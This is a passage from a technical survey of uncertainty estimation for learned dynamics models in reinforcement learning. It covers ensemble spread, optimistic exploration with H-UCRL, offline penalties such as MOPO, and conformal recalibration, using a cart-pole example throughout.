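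Far from the data, members may agree because they extrapolate in the same way. The effect of gravity on the pole is proportional to the sine of the pole's angle. Up to 12 degrees, the sine differs from the angle in radians by less than 1 per cent, so recordings within that range fit a straight line almost perfectly. If every network continued that line, they would all overestimate the effect by 21 per cent at 60 degrees and by 57 per cent at 90 degrees, with hardly any spread. In practice, different starting weights often make networks diverge outside the data, but nothing in the training makes their spread match the error.

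Luo and Ma's method in *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2022) keeps a learning controller away from unsafe states, and it requires a calibrated model. They call obtaining one with a theoretical guarantee a challenging open question, especially under distribution shift. As an approximation, they train an ensemble and treat the members' mean predictions as the set of possible next states. They also expand the certified safe region gradually as new data arrive, which limits how far the model has to extrapolate.

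### What theory finds for very wide networks

For infinitely wide networks, it is possible to calculate exactly what the members' disagreement measures. Let x be a state and action, X the recorded inputs and Y the recorded outcomes. If training minimises the squared error completely, member b ends up as

f_b(x) = f_b⁰(x) + w(x) · (Y − f_b⁰(X)),

where f_b⁰ is the network before training. The weights w(x) depend on the architecture and the recorded inputs and are the same for every member. When all members train on the same data, the term w(x) · Y is also the same for all of them, so it cancels when the mean is subtracted. The spread therefore depends on where the data lie but not on the outcomes. It is equally large whether f is a gentle curve or a jagged one, so it cannot reveal that the networks fit f badly between the data points.

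The main result of Zanger and colleagues illustrates this in another way. Random network distillation trains one network to copy a second, randomly initialised network at the recorded inputs, then uses the copying error as a measure of unfamiliarity. It never uses the recorded outcomes, but in the infinitely wide limit its expected squared error equals the variance of an ensemble, up to a factor of two. In a small experiment with ten training points, the two quantities grew closer as the networks became wider, including at widths people use in practice.

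An ensemble's spread can be sound even if it ignores the outcomes. The variance of a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian model for unknown functions, does not depend on them either once its settings are fixed. It depends on a kernel, a function that describes how strongly the values at two inputs are related. A Gaussian process uses the same kernel to describe which functions are possible before seeing data and to update that description from the data. An ensemble of wide networks uses two different kernels for these purposes. One describes how untrained networks vary, and the other, the neural tangent kernel, describes how training at one input changes the prediction at another. The ensemble's variance is generally a Bayesian posterior variance only if the two kernels are proportional. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) also finds that the variance from random starting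 weights differs from Bayesian uncertainty in classification, although each network resembles the most probable function under a different prior mean.

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, reach a more critical conclusion about a simpler model. They train only the output weights of networks whose hidden features are random and fixed. These networks have more features than data points, so they fit the data perfectly. The paper proves that the average of infinitely many such networks equals a single infinitely wide one. The variance of the members around this average is therefore their expected squared distance from the infinitely wide network. This variance measures how much the prediction would change with more capacity, whereas epistemic uncertainty concerns the distance from f.

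If the features follow a normal distribution, the ensemble's variance is proportional to that of a Gaussian process, with a factor of 1/(D − N − 1) for D features and N data points. With six data points, doubling the features from 200 to 400 would roughly halve the variance without any new data. For more realistic features, the two variances are not even proportional. In an experiment with six data points and 200 features of a common type, the ensemble's variance differed substantially from the Gaussian process variance across the input range.

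In this model the spread disappears as the networks become wider, because the output weights start at zero. The spread remains in the limit that Zanger and colleagues study, because each network starts as a different random function and retains part of that function in regions away from the data. The width of the interval thus depends on how the engineer initialises the networks, a choice unrelated to f.

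These results rule out a general statistical justification for the spread, but it may still be useful. Neither theory accounts for the finite width of real networks or for the way they learn features. Dern and colleagues cite experiments on trained networks in which Abe and colleagues found that ensemble variance correlated strongly with the improvement expected from a larger model.

### The Bayesian case for ensembles, and repairs

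Supporters of ensembles argue that training from different starting points approximates a Bayesian average over possible models. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) describes this argument, made by Wilson and Izmailov, and notes that ensembles had outperformed existing Bayesian neural networks at quantifying uncertainty. Jain and Bates give a small demonstration in which 100 logistic regressions fit to resampled data looked very similar to 100 samples from the exact Bayesian posterior, but the model was correctly specified and had only two parameters.

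Even exact Bayesian inference would not guarantee that its intervals contain the true dynamics f. Bayesian intervals have their stated coverage on average over functions drawn from the prior, the distribution over functions assumed before seeing any data. A dynamics model has to predict one particular f, which may be very unusual under a prior that comes from random network weights.

Several methods try to bring ensembles closer to a Bayesian posterior. Randomised prior functions, which Osband and colleagues introduced in 2018, add a fixed random network to each member and train the rest of the member so that the sum fits the data. The trained part compensates for the random part near the recordings, but elsewhere it has no data to learn this from, so the members still disagree. This addresses the case where all networks extrapolate in the same way. However, the engineer chooses the scale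 of the random networks, and for very wide networks, doubling that scale doubles their contribution to each member's deviation from the mean, whatever the true error is.

Anchored ensembling (Pearce et al., as described by Arcieri et al.) draws a random set of weights for each member and penalises the member for moving away from them during training. This prevents the members from converging to similar parameters. Pearce et al. prove that the method samples from the true Bayesian posterior under two conditions, which ordinary networks only partly meet.

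*Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* instead adds a random function chosen to make the two kernels match, which gives an exact Bayesian posterior in the infinite-width limit. *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) reports that this method did well on the original toy regression problem but poorly on another, probably because the infinite-width limit approximates real networks badly. This is weak evidence against the method, since it comes from one toy problem in a paper that proposes a competing method.

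All three repairs make the members differ more, or in a more principled way, but none measures the bias the members share. Jiménez and colleagues therefore recommend checking for bias separately with held-out data or expert knowledge, and treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds. This lower-bound advice applies to the uncertainty of a single trained network, but for the mean of several nearly independent networks, the spread can also be too large, as in the first row of the table.

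## What planning requires of an uncertainty set

The harm from a miscalibrated spread depends on how the planner uses it. An algorithm that explores optimistically needs the true dynamics to lie inside the band μ ± βσ, because it plans only with dynamics in that band. A planner that maximises expected reward needs predicted probabilities that match how often outcomes occur. Methods that learn from a fixed dataset subtract a penalty where the model may be wrong, and need only a bound on the error up to an unknown constant.

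### Exploring by assuming the best

Before each attempt at the task, H-UCRL, the exploration algorithm of Curi and colleagues, searches for the policy and the dynamics function f̃ in the uncertainty set that together give the highest predicted reward. It then runs that policy on the real system. If f̃ was close to the true dynamics, the policy does well. Otherwise, the attempt tends to yield data from states where the model was uncertain, which narrow the set.

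Searching directly through all the functions in the set is intractable in general. H-UCRL instead writes each of them as

f̃(s, a) = μ(s, a) + β σ(s, a) η(s, a),

where η has one component for each state dimension, and each component lies between −1 and 1. In the earlier example with a mean of 1.01, a spread of 0.027 and β = 2, setting η to −1 gives an angular velocity of about 0.955, the lower edge of the interval. If a slower fall leads to more reward, the planner will choose that value.

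The planner can therefore treat η as an extra action, which Curi and colleagues call a hallucinated control because the real system has no such input. The reward does not penalize η, but η can move the next state only within the band. With q action dimensions and p state dimensions, the planner now chooses q + p inputs, which any ordinary planning algorithm can handle. The cart would have five inputs, one for the push and four for η. The simulated humanoid that Sukhija and colleagues use would have 88 instead of 21, which makes the search much harder.

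One-step intervals are enough for this planner, even though the simulated path and the real one usually differ after the first step. If the band contains f at every state, some choice of η reproduces f exactly at every step, so the planner can simulate the best real path.

Thompson sampling, a rival approach, picks one plausible model at random and plans with it for a whole attempt. That model has to be right, or wrong in a helpful direction, at every step. Curi and colleagues estimate that if B ensemble members vary enough for one-step predictions, N-step predictions would need B^N members, which is nearly 10 million when B is 5 and N is 10.

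Without containment, exploration can stall. Suppose all the networks underestimate how far a push swings a hanging pole, and even the upper edge of the band is too low. No choice of η then produces a swing-up, so the planner may leave the pole hanging and never collect the data that would correct the model. Malik and colleagues describe the same problem with two options, where the algorithm does not select the better one if the model underestimates it and gives it a narrow interval.

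### The regret bound

Regret is the total reward an algorithm loses, over all its attempts, compared with always using the best policy. Let T be the number of attempts and N, from here on, the number of steps in each. Curi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, H-UCRL's regret is at most

R_T = O( L_σ^N β^N √(T N³ I_T) ).

Here L_σ limits how quickly the spread can change between states, and β is the multiplier at the last attempt. I_T measures how hard the system is to learn. It is the sum of the squared spread at every transition, measured just before that transition is collected, for the worst possible sequence of data. The O omits constants such as how sensitive the reward and true dynamics are to small changes in the state. The theorem assumes containment and that the dynamics, spread, policies and reward all change at a limited rate.

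The proof bounds the regret of an attempt by the gap between the predicted and actual reward of the chosen policy, because under containment the best predicted reward is at least as high as the best real one. This gap depends on how far the simulated path strays from the real one. After one step, both states lie within βσ of the mean prediction, so they are at most 2βσ apart. At each later step, the system may increase the existing distance between the states, and the spread at the simulated state may exceed the spread at the real one by up to L_σ times that distance. Repeating this over N steps produces the powers of N in the bound.

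A wide band therefore makes the bound much larger. With N = 10, doubling β multiplies the bound by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. With 50 steps, or one second of the cart's movement, raising β by 10 per cent multiplies it by about 117.

These figures are upper limits on regret rather than regret itself, and they partly reflect how the bound was simplified. Before simplification, the gap grows by a factor of roughly 1 + L_f + 2βL_σ per step, where L_f is the sensitivity of the true dynamics. If L_f = 1 and βL_σ = 0.1, doubling β raises this factor from 2.2 to 2.4, and the bound for ten steps becomes only about 4.4 times as large. Curi and colleagues show that if L_f is known in advance, the factor L_σ^N β^N shrinks to the square root of L_f β. They accept the larger factor in exchange for a practical algorithm.

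The bound is useful only if I_T grows more slowly than T. If the spread never shrinks, I_T and the whole bound are proportional to T, and the algorithm could lose the same amount on every attempt forever. Making the band very wide is therefore not enough to get a useful bound. The same problem arises if σ includes the noise variance, because I_T then grows in proportion to T even after the model has learned f perfectly.

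### Why the guarantee covers Gaussian processes

Proofs of both containment and slow growth of I_T exist for Gaussian processes. They assume that f belongs to the space of functions that the kernel generates, and that its norm in this space is at most some number B. The norm is roughly a measure of how irregular f is by the kernel's standards. Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, give the multiplier explicitly:

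β = B + s √( 2(Γ + p log(1/δ)) ),

where s is the standard deviation of the noise and p is the number of state dimensions. Γ is the maximum information gain, the most that a dataset of the given size could reveal about f. For common kernels, it grows much more slowly than the dataset, and Curi and colleagues use it to bound I_T.

For the cart, with B = 2, s = 0.1, Γ = 50 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives β = 3.1. Raising B to 10 gives β = 11.1. An engineer rarely knows B and may not be able to infer it from the recordings, because a function can be smooth at the recorded states and very irregular between them. B must be very large if the cart's track has a bumper at the end and the kernel favours smooth functions.

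Even with a correct B, the regret bound is little help in predicting how long learning takes. For a common kernel, Curi and colleagues' bound contains the factor (p²(p + q))^((N+1)/2). With the cart's four state dimensions and one action dimension, this is 80^5.5, or about 29 billion, for ten steps. The bound on average regret after T attempts falls in proportion to 1/√T, apart from logarithmic factors, so cancelling this factor alone takes about 10²¹ attempts.

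There is no comparable proof for neural networks. Curi and colleagues note that one cannot prove slow growth of I_T for models in general. Containment is also harder to establish, because no formula like the one above gives β for an ensemble. If the members agree exactly on a wrong prediction, σ is zero there and no value of β makes the set contain the true dynamics. Curi and colleagues' experiments with ensembles therefore test H-UCRL without a guarantee from its theorem.

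Sukhija and colleagues avoid the factor β^N with a simpler algorithm, SOMBRL. It plans with the mean prediction μ and adds a bonus of λ times the size of the spread to the reward at each step. Its regret bound for Gaussian processes is proportional to Γ^(3/2) √T, with no term that grows exponentially with the number of steps. The analysis rests on an inequality that Iten and colleagues state in general form. Under containment, a policy's real total reward differs from its reward under μ by at most λ times the expected sum of the spreads along its path, where

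λ = R_max N β / s

and R_max is the largest reward per step. Adding the bonus therefore gives an upper limit on the real reward, and doubling β only doubles λ.

This result relies on noise. If two predicted next states differ by much less than s, the noise makes their distributions overlap almost completely, so the policy's future reward is similar for both. As s approaches zero, λ grows without limit, so this form of the bound is useless for a noise-free simulator. In practice, Sukhija and colleagues tune λ, sometimes automatically. In their comparison on Gaussian process models, H-UCRL took about three times as much computing time as their method.

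The Gaussian process guarantee also fails if the system changes over time. If the cart's motor wears out, old recordings pull μ towards dynamics that no longer apply, while the variance keeps shrinking as though every recording were still valid. Iten and colleagues add to the error bound a term that grows with the accumulated change in f, and they discard old data at regular intervals or with a sliding window. In a simulation of a pendulum whose motor weakened rapidly, both methods recovered their performance, but a model trained on all the data did not.

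### Worst cases and safety

The same uncertainty set can also represent bad outcomes. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Curi, Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) adds an adversary that disturbs the system, such as someone who keeps nudging the cart. Its algorithm, RH-UCRL, chooses the controller's policy by assuming the most favourable dynamics in the set while allowing for the worst nudges. It then chooses the adversary's policy by assuming the least favourable dynamics. After the last attempt, it returns the policy with the highest pessimistic estimate.

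That estimate is a lower limit on real performance only if the set contains f. If it does not, an engineer may deploy a controller, wrongly believing it can withstand every nudge the adversary could give. This is usually worse than what happens in exploration when the set does not contain f, which is a missed discovery.

*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* extended the method to safety constraints in 2026. The nudges that reduce reward the most may not be the ones that cause the most dangerous behaviour, so a single adversary cannot represent both. The paper replaces the usual weighted sum of reward and safety with a heavy penalty that applies only when the policy violates the constraint. Its regret bound again contains β to the power of the number of steps.

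The safety guarantee limits the total violation over all attempts, and a very safe attempt cannot offset an unsafe one. Violations can still occur during learning, because the policy only has to be safe under the most favourable dynamics. For neural networks, the paper relies on recalibrating one-step predictions to meet its containment assumption, as the 2021 paper does.

### Planning on expected reward

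Many planners average the predicted reward over the ensemble rather than looking for the best or worst function in the set. This treats each member of a five-member ensemble as having a 20 per cent chance of being right, so the spread of the predictions affects the average. If the mean predicted pole angle is 11 degrees and an attempt fails at 12, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 degrees gives a 69 per cent chance of survival. With a standard deviation of 1 degree, the chance is 84 per cent. An overconfident model can therefore make a risky plan look better than a safe one.

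Malik and colleagues offer a theoretical argument that calibration is what such planners need. It concerns discrete outcomes, where calibration means that among all cases in which the model gives an outcome probability p, the outcome occurs in a share p of them. Their lemma states that if a model Q is calibrated for an input X and outcome Y, then for any function G,

E[G(Y)] = E_X [ E_{Y∼Q(·|X)} G(Y) ].

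A calibrated model gives the right average for any quantity that depends on the outcome, as long as the average is also taken over the inputs. Their theorem applies this to control, showing that in a system with finitely many states and actions, a policy has the same value under calibrated dynamics as under the true dynamics.

The theorem is correct, but its assumptions make it of little use for planning. It assumes that the model is calibrated on the states and actions that occur when the system runs the evaluated policy for a long time. A planner compares many policies, most of which it has never run, and a model calibrated on recordings from one policy may not be calibrated for another.

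The value in the theorem is also an average over this long-run distribution of states. By the lemma, the model's predicted next states have the same overall distribution as the real ones, so the distribution stays the same however many steps the model simulates. The policy's value is therefore its average reward per step divided by 1 − γ, where the discount factor γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to that of the step before. Anyone who has run the policy long enough to check calibration could calculate this value from the recorded rewards without a model.

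A calibrated model can rank two actions in the wrong order. In the following example, the model does not distinguish two states, A and B, and the four combinations of state and push are equally common in the data.

| State | Push | True chance that the pole stays up | Model's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | left | 40% | 60% |
| A | right | 60% | 40% |
| B | left | 80% | 60% |
| B | right | 20% | 40% |

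The model is calibrated, because the pole stays up in 60 per cent of the cases where the forecast is 60 per cent and in 40 per cent of the cases where it is 40 per cent. The model also correctly predicts a 50 per cent success rate for a policy that pushes at random. But a planner using it would push left in both states and succeed 60 per cent of the time. Pushing right in A instead would raise the overall success rate to 70 per cent.

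The planner can choose well only if the frequencies are right for each state and action it compares, or at least accurate enough to rank the actions correctly. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that an uncalibrated model may still be effective if it ranks actions correctly. The gains they report from recalibration in experiments are evidence for recalibrating, but the theorem does not explain them.

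### Penalties for learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the engineer has a fixed set of recordings and cannot collect more, so no later attempt will expose the errors that the planner exploits. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, respond by lowering the reward wherever the model may be wrong:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a),

where u estimates the model's error. This is SOMBRL's bonus with the sign reversed. The bonus gives an upper limit on real performance, and the penalty gives a lower one.

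The justification for the penalty starts from an exact formula. The policy's predicted total reward minus its real total reward equals γ times the sum of the value errors at each step along the model's predicted path. The value error at a step is the future reward the policy would really earn, on average, from the predicted next state minus what it would earn from the true one. If a constant c converts dynamics errors into value errors, and u is at least as large as the dynamics error everywhere, then setting λ = γc makes the penalised total reward a lower bound on the real total reward.

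The choice of c depends on what u bounds. If u bounds the total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions, then c is the maximum reward per step divided by 1 − γ. With a maximum reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, λ is 99, so an error of 0.01 subtracts 0.99 from the reward for that step. For deterministic dynamics, u can instead bound the distance between the predicted and true next states. Then c is the maximum rate at which value changes with the state, which Yu and colleagues say is generally impossible to verify.

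In the second version, the spread only needs to bound the error up to a constant, because if the error is never more than k times σ, an engineer can use σ as u and multiply λ by k. Since c is also unknown, one tuned value of λ can account for both k and c. The requirement is also weaker than containment because the formula adds up errors along a path, so a penalty that is too small at one state does no harm if it is correspondingly too large at others on the same path.

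An excessive penalty makes the policy too cautious, but the two-sided bound implies that the chosen policy can fall short of any other policy by at most 2λ times the sum of u along that other policy's predicted path. Doubling u only doubles this limit, whereas doubling β could multiply H-UCRL's bound by 1,024.

Implementations are not guaranteed to meet even the weaker requirement. Yu and colleagues analyse an ideal u but estimate the error with heuristics based on the model's predicted variance. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), the original work tried only the largest noise estimate among the ensemble members, and Lu and colleagues later compared it with other measures. Since a noise estimate does not indicate missing data, this u may be small where the model is worst. *Survival Instinct in Offline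 Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the MOPO paper gives no specific penalty that is provably correct. In its own analysis, a provably correct penalty would be about as large as the highest possible total reward, which would effectively forbid actions outside the data.

If MOPO's penalty works without being a valid bound, it is probably because the penalty ranks errors roughly correctly and so steers the policy away from the worst ones. *Model-based Offline Policy Optimization with Adversarial Network* (2023) plotted the penalty against the model's actual error and found that the penalties were mostly too high relative to the errors. However, it rescaled both quantities to run from 0 to 1, so the comparison cannot show whether the penalty was a valid bound. The test points also came from the dataset, where errors matter least, and the paper proposes a competing method.

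A penalty proportional to ensemble spread can lead to a poor choice of plan even when the spread ranks the plans correctly by possible model error. Suppose three plans have predicted rewards of 10, 14 and 6, and model error could lower these by up to 1, 10 and 0. If their spreads are 0.1, 0.2 and 0, the ranking is correct. Subtracting λ times the spread with λ = 10 gives penalised rewards of 9, 12 and 6, so the planner picks the second plan, which may earn only 4. With λ = 50, the penalised rewards are 5, 4 and 6, so it picks the third plan, although the first would earn at least 9. No value of λ makes both penalties the right size, because the ratio of error to spread is 10 for the first plan and 50 for the second.

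Ranking matters more directly for methods that use a cutoff. MOReL, developed by Kidambi and colleagues, ends a simulated path once the uncertainty passes a threshold. Any measure that ranks the states in the same order gives the same result if the engineer adjusts the threshold to match. For MOPO, Yu and colleagues prefer a gradual penalty because it lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. Weighing that risk against the reward requires a spread that is roughly proportional to the error.

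## Recalibration, and whether it makes the set contain the true dynamics

Recalibration compares a trained model's intervals with held-out outcomes and adjusts the intervals without retraining the networks. If new data resemble the held-out data, the adjusted intervals have the right average coverage. For neural networks, Curi and colleagues also rely on recalibration to justify H-UCRL's assumption that the set contains the true dynamics, which is a much stronger requirement than average coverage.

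### Correcting the forecast probabilities

Kuleshov and colleagues recalibrate a model that outputs a cumulative distribution F_t for each outcome y_t. For an ensemble, this could be a normal distribution with the ensemble's mean and spread.

1. Set aside a calibration set of T transitions.
2. For each transition, compute F_t(y_t), the probability that the model gave to values no higher than the actual outcome.
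3. For each of these probabilities p, compute the observed frequency P̂(p), which is the share of the T transitions with F_t(y_t) ≤ p.
4. Fit an increasing function R to the pairs (p, P̂(p)), and from then on use R(F(y)) in place of F(y).

In their example, only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below the model's 95 per cent quantile. R then maps 0.95 to 0.80, so the old 95 per cent quantile becomes the new 80 per cent quantile. The new 95 per cent quantile is the old quantile that 95 of the 100 outcomes fall below. Suppose that is the old 99.8 per cent quantile. For a normal forecast of the pole's angular velocity with mean 1.01 and standard deviation 0.027, the 95 per cent quantile then moves from about 1.05 to about 1.09.

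Kuleshov and colleagues recommend isotonic regression for R, which finds the best-fitting function that never decreases and assumes nothing else about its shape. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* that P̂ never decreases either, so isotonic regression fits the pairs perfectly. The corrected model is therefore always calibrated on the calibration set, and testing its calibration requires fresh data.

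Kuleshov and colleagues advise using a separate calibration set, although in their experiments they fitted the recalibrator R to the training data and saw no significant overfitting. The advice matters more for a dynamics model because a large network can fit transitions from a noise-free simulator almost exactly. Its training errors are then much smaller than its errors on new transitions, and fitting R to the training errors would make the intervals too narrow. If data are too scarce to set any aside, an engineer can split them into K parts, train K models that each leave out one part, fit a recalibrator for each model on the part it left out, and average the results.

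The method can break down when a model is very overconfident. *CRUDE* notes that the method needs an invertible calibration curve, which overconfident models typically lack.

Suppose 10 of 100 outcomes lie more than ten spreads above the mean. A normal distribution gives each of them an F_t(y_t) so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1. At most 90 outcomes then have values below 1, so the new 95 per cent quantile does not exist. *CRUDE* (2020) also finds that the method makes forecasts less sharp.

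The score z = (y − μ)/σ avoids the rounding problem because scores of 10 and 20 remain distinct. Kuleshov and colleagues allow R to take any increasing function of y as input, and suggest this one for networks that predict their own standard deviation. It suits a deterministic ensemble equally well because it needs only a mean and a spread. If 5 per cent of the calibration scores are below −1 and 95 per cent are below 4, the central 90 per cent interval runs from μ − σ to μ + 4σ, or from about 0.98 to 1.12 in the example. The interval extends further above μ than below it because this model tends to predict too low. The plain error y − μ would also work as a score, but every interval would have the same width.

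### One multiplier and its guarantee

H-UCRL's band is symmetric, so an engineer has to find only one number, β. Levi and colleagues multiply every predicted standard deviation by a constant s, chosen to make the held-out outcomes as likely as possible. For normal forecasts, the best s is the root mean square of the scores. If s is 2, the 90 per cent interval is μ ± 3.3σ. This multiplier gives the right coverage only if the scores roughly follow a normal distribution.

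Setting β from the ranked scores removes that condition. With 99 calibration transitions, the engineer computes the score |y − μ|/σ for each and takes the 90th smallest as β. If β is 3.4, the interval in the example widens from [0.955, 1.065] to about [0.917, 1.103] and includes the true value of 1.10.

This procedure is called split conformal prediction. For coverage of 1 − α with n calibration transitions, β is the k-th smallest score, where

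k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. The guarantee is

P(|y − μ| ≤ βσ) ≥ 1 − α.

It requires the calibration transitions and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Under this condition, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90. The network's errors can have any shape, and the only requirement on the network is that it was not trained on the calibration set.

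Kuleshov and colleagues guarantee calibration given enough independent data, but don't state how much is enough. In *Modular Conformal Calibration*, Marx, Zhao and colleagues (2022) show that Kuleshov's algorithm belongs to the same family as conformal prediction, and prove a bound for finite samples. If R maps the i-th smallest of n scores to i/(n + 1), the coverage at every level p is within 1/(n + 1) of p, which is one percentage point with 99 transitions.

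These probabilities average over possible calibration sets as well as new transitions. For one particular set of 99, the true coverage of a 90 per cent interval typically differs from 90 per cent by about 3 percentage points. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this. To be 95 per cent sure of at least 90 per cent coverage with 1,000 transitions, the engineer takes the 939th smallest score instead of the 901st.

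### The claim about containment

Curi and colleagues cite Kuleshov and colleagues' algorithm and the work of Malik and colleagues as evidence that researchers know how to construct calibrated one-step intervals. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) says more cautiously that one-step predictions of neural networks can be recalibrated. That is true, but recalibration provides only average calibration, which falls short of ensuring that the set contains the true dynamics f in several separate ways. More data can narrow some of these gaps, but others require assumptions about f.

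### An average over states

Levi and colleagues show that a forecast can be perfectly calibrated on average even if its interval widths are random. In their example, the outcome y follows a standard normal distribution. The model draws a random number z from the same distribution, regardless of the input, and forecasts a Cauchy distribution with scale |z|. This forecast is calibrated on average because the ratio of two independent standard normal variables follows a standard Cauchy distribution. Its 90 per cent interval is ±6.3|z|. When z is 0.05, the interval contains the outcome only 25 per cent of the time, and when z is 1 it almost always does. Averaged over z, the coverage is exactly 90 per cent.

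*CRUDE* replies that this criticism confuses calibration with sharpness. The reply is fair as a point about terminology, because a forecast with random widths is calibrated but less sharp than it could be. The reply does not help with containment, which depends on whether the interval is wide enough at each state. Marx and colleagues' theorem confirms that average calibration does not depend on the choice of score, so even a spread unrelated to the error would pass a test of average calibration.

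Stricter definitions of calibration average over fewer cases. Levi and colleagues require that among all predictions with a given σ, the mean squared error equals σ². In *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation*, Kuleshov and Deshpande (2022) enforce a stronger property, that among all cases with the same forecast distribution, the outcomes have exactly that distribution. They fit a second model that predicts the outcome's distribution from features of the forecast, such as its quantiles.

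Suppose the typical error is 0.05 both where the spread is 0.01 and where it is 0.05. No single multiplier can correct both spreads, but a recalibrator that takes σ as an input can learn to multiply the smaller one by 5 and leave the larger one unchanged. It still gives the same interval to two states with the same forecast, even when their errors differ. This happens if the ensemble predicts the same mean and spread just before the bumper as on open track.

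Calibration at each state would close this gap, but data alone are not enough to achieve it. Marx and colleagues observe that many inputs appear only once in a dataset, so learning the correct distribution for each one requires further assumptions.

### Noise in the outcomes

Recalibration widens the interval to cover the noise as well as f. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the ensemble's spread is 0.02 and the mean prediction is nearly right. An interval that contains 90 per cent of outcomes then has a half-width of about 0.165, so recalibration sets β to about 8, although 2 might have been enough to cover f.

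The extra width makes containment more likely, but it loosens H-UCRL's regret bound. The bound contains β^N, so raising β from 2 to 8 multiplies it by about a million over ten steps. More data do not solve the problem, because if they reduce the spread to 0.005, recalibration raises β to about 33 and the half-width stays at 0.165.

Noisy outcomes still limit how often the interval can fail to contain f, provided the noise is equally likely to push the outcome up or down. If f lies above the interval at some state, the outcome can land inside only when the noise pushes it down, which happens at most half the time. The same argument applies if f lies below. The interval therefore misses at least 50 per cent of outcomes at every state where it fails to contain f. If it misses 10 per cent of outcomes on average, it can fail to contain f at no more than 20 per cent of states, weighted by how often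 they occur in the data. In a noise-free system the limit is 10 per cent.

This guarantee applies to the true dynamics and requires only symmetric noise and exchangeable data. It would still allow the band to exclude the true dynamics at one state in five.

An engineer who can reset the system exactly, as in a simulator, can reduce the noise by repeating each calibration transition and averaging the outcomes. Averaging 100 repeats reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 0.1 to 0.01. If the model's typical error equals the spread of 0.02, β is then about 1.8.

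### Many dimensions and many steps

An interval for one state dimension covers only that dimension. If a system has 17 dimensions, each interval has 95 per cent coverage and the misses are independent, all 17 intervals contain their true values simultaneously only 42 per cent of the time.

The engineer can easily close this gap by using the largest |y − μ|/σ over all dimensions as the score for each calibration transition. β then applies to all dimensions jointly. The band becomes wider, because the largest of the 17 ratios is usually much larger than a typical one.

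Covering many steps takes more data. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, divide the permitted failure probability by the number of steps in the plan. If a 500-step attempt with the cart may fail with probability 0.05, each step may fail with probability 0.0001. With fewer than 9,999 calibration transitions, k is then larger than the number of scores, so the interval is infinitely wide.

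Another option is to treat each attempt as one unit and score it by its largest error at any step, as Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues do for predicted paths. Nineteen attempts are enough for 95 per cent coverage if β is set to the largest of their scores. At 500 steps each, they contain 9,500 transitions, so the amount of data is similar. This method has the advantage of requiring only the attempts to be exchangeable. Consecutive transitions within an attempt are not exchangeable, because the pole's position at one step largely determines its position at the next.

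*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) describes dividing the failure probability among steps as naive. It gets tighter bounds with the same coverage by using a method from Cleaveland and colleagues that optimises the weights in the score.

All these methods cover one future attempt or some other finite number of predictions. Containment must hold for every state and action, and the cart has infinitely many, so dividing δ among them leaves no failure probability for each one. Containment must also hold jointly over all rounds of data collection. Malik and colleagues retrain the model and refit the recalibrator after each round, but their definition of calibration applies to one model and independent transitions, so it gives no joint guarantee over rounds.

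### Members that agree and are wrong

A multiplier cannot fix an interval whose spread is close to zero. Suppose the members agree closely on a wrong prediction in 8 of the 99 calibration transitions, which gives scores above 100, and the other 91 scores are below 4. The 90th smallest score is then below 4, however large the eight errors are, so the intervals achieve 90 per cent coverage while missing those eight cases.

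With 12 such transitions instead of 8, only 87 scores are below 4, so β jumps above 100. In the example with a spread of 0.027, the band would reach more than 2.7 radians per second on either side of the mean. The planner would have almost no information about the pole, even at states where the ensemble is accurate.

Kuleshov and colleagues' more flexible R has the same weakness when it takes z as its input, because it still measures every error in units of σ. A simple remedy is to add a small constant to the spread before computing the scores. This gives every interval a minimum width, but also widens intervals that were already wide enough.

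Nath and colleagues train a separate network to predict the size and shape of the model's errors, instead of using ensemble disagreement, and scale its output with conformal prediction. This network can learn that errors are large just before the bumper, even if every dynamics model in an ensemble would have agreed there. It can only learn this from recordings near the bumper, so it does not help where there is no data.

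A single multiplier works best when the spread is roughly proportional to the error but too small. A spread that only ranks errors correctly, as in the robot model that Singh audited, partly meets this condition.

### States that the next policy visits

The calibration guarantee applies to new transitions that resemble the calibration set, but a planner uses the model to choose a policy that behaves differently from the one that produced that set. Kuleshov and colleagues warn that a shift in the data distribution can make recalibrated estimates worse.

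Coverage can fall sharply when the policy changes. Suppose the pole is nearly upright in 90 per cent of the calibration transitions, where the band contains 98 per cent of outcomes, and swinging widely in the other 10 per cent, where it contains 18 per cent. Average coverage is then 90 per cent. If the next policy spends 90 per cent of its time in wide swings, coverage falls to 26 per cent, although neither the model nor the cart has changed.

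Malik and colleagues' procedure responds late to such a shift. After each round, it pools all the data collected so far and splits them into training and calibration sets. After ten equal rounds, only a tenth of the calibration data comes from the latest policy, and none comes from the policy the planner will choose next.

Randomly splitting transitions between the training and calibration sets can hide the problem. A calibration transition then often has a neighbour in the training set from 0.02 seconds earlier, so the calibration errors look almost as small as training errors. Splitting by whole attempts avoids this, but it makes clear how few independent cases there are. Singh found that an apparent result from four held-out trajectories of 400 steps each was an artefact of having only four.

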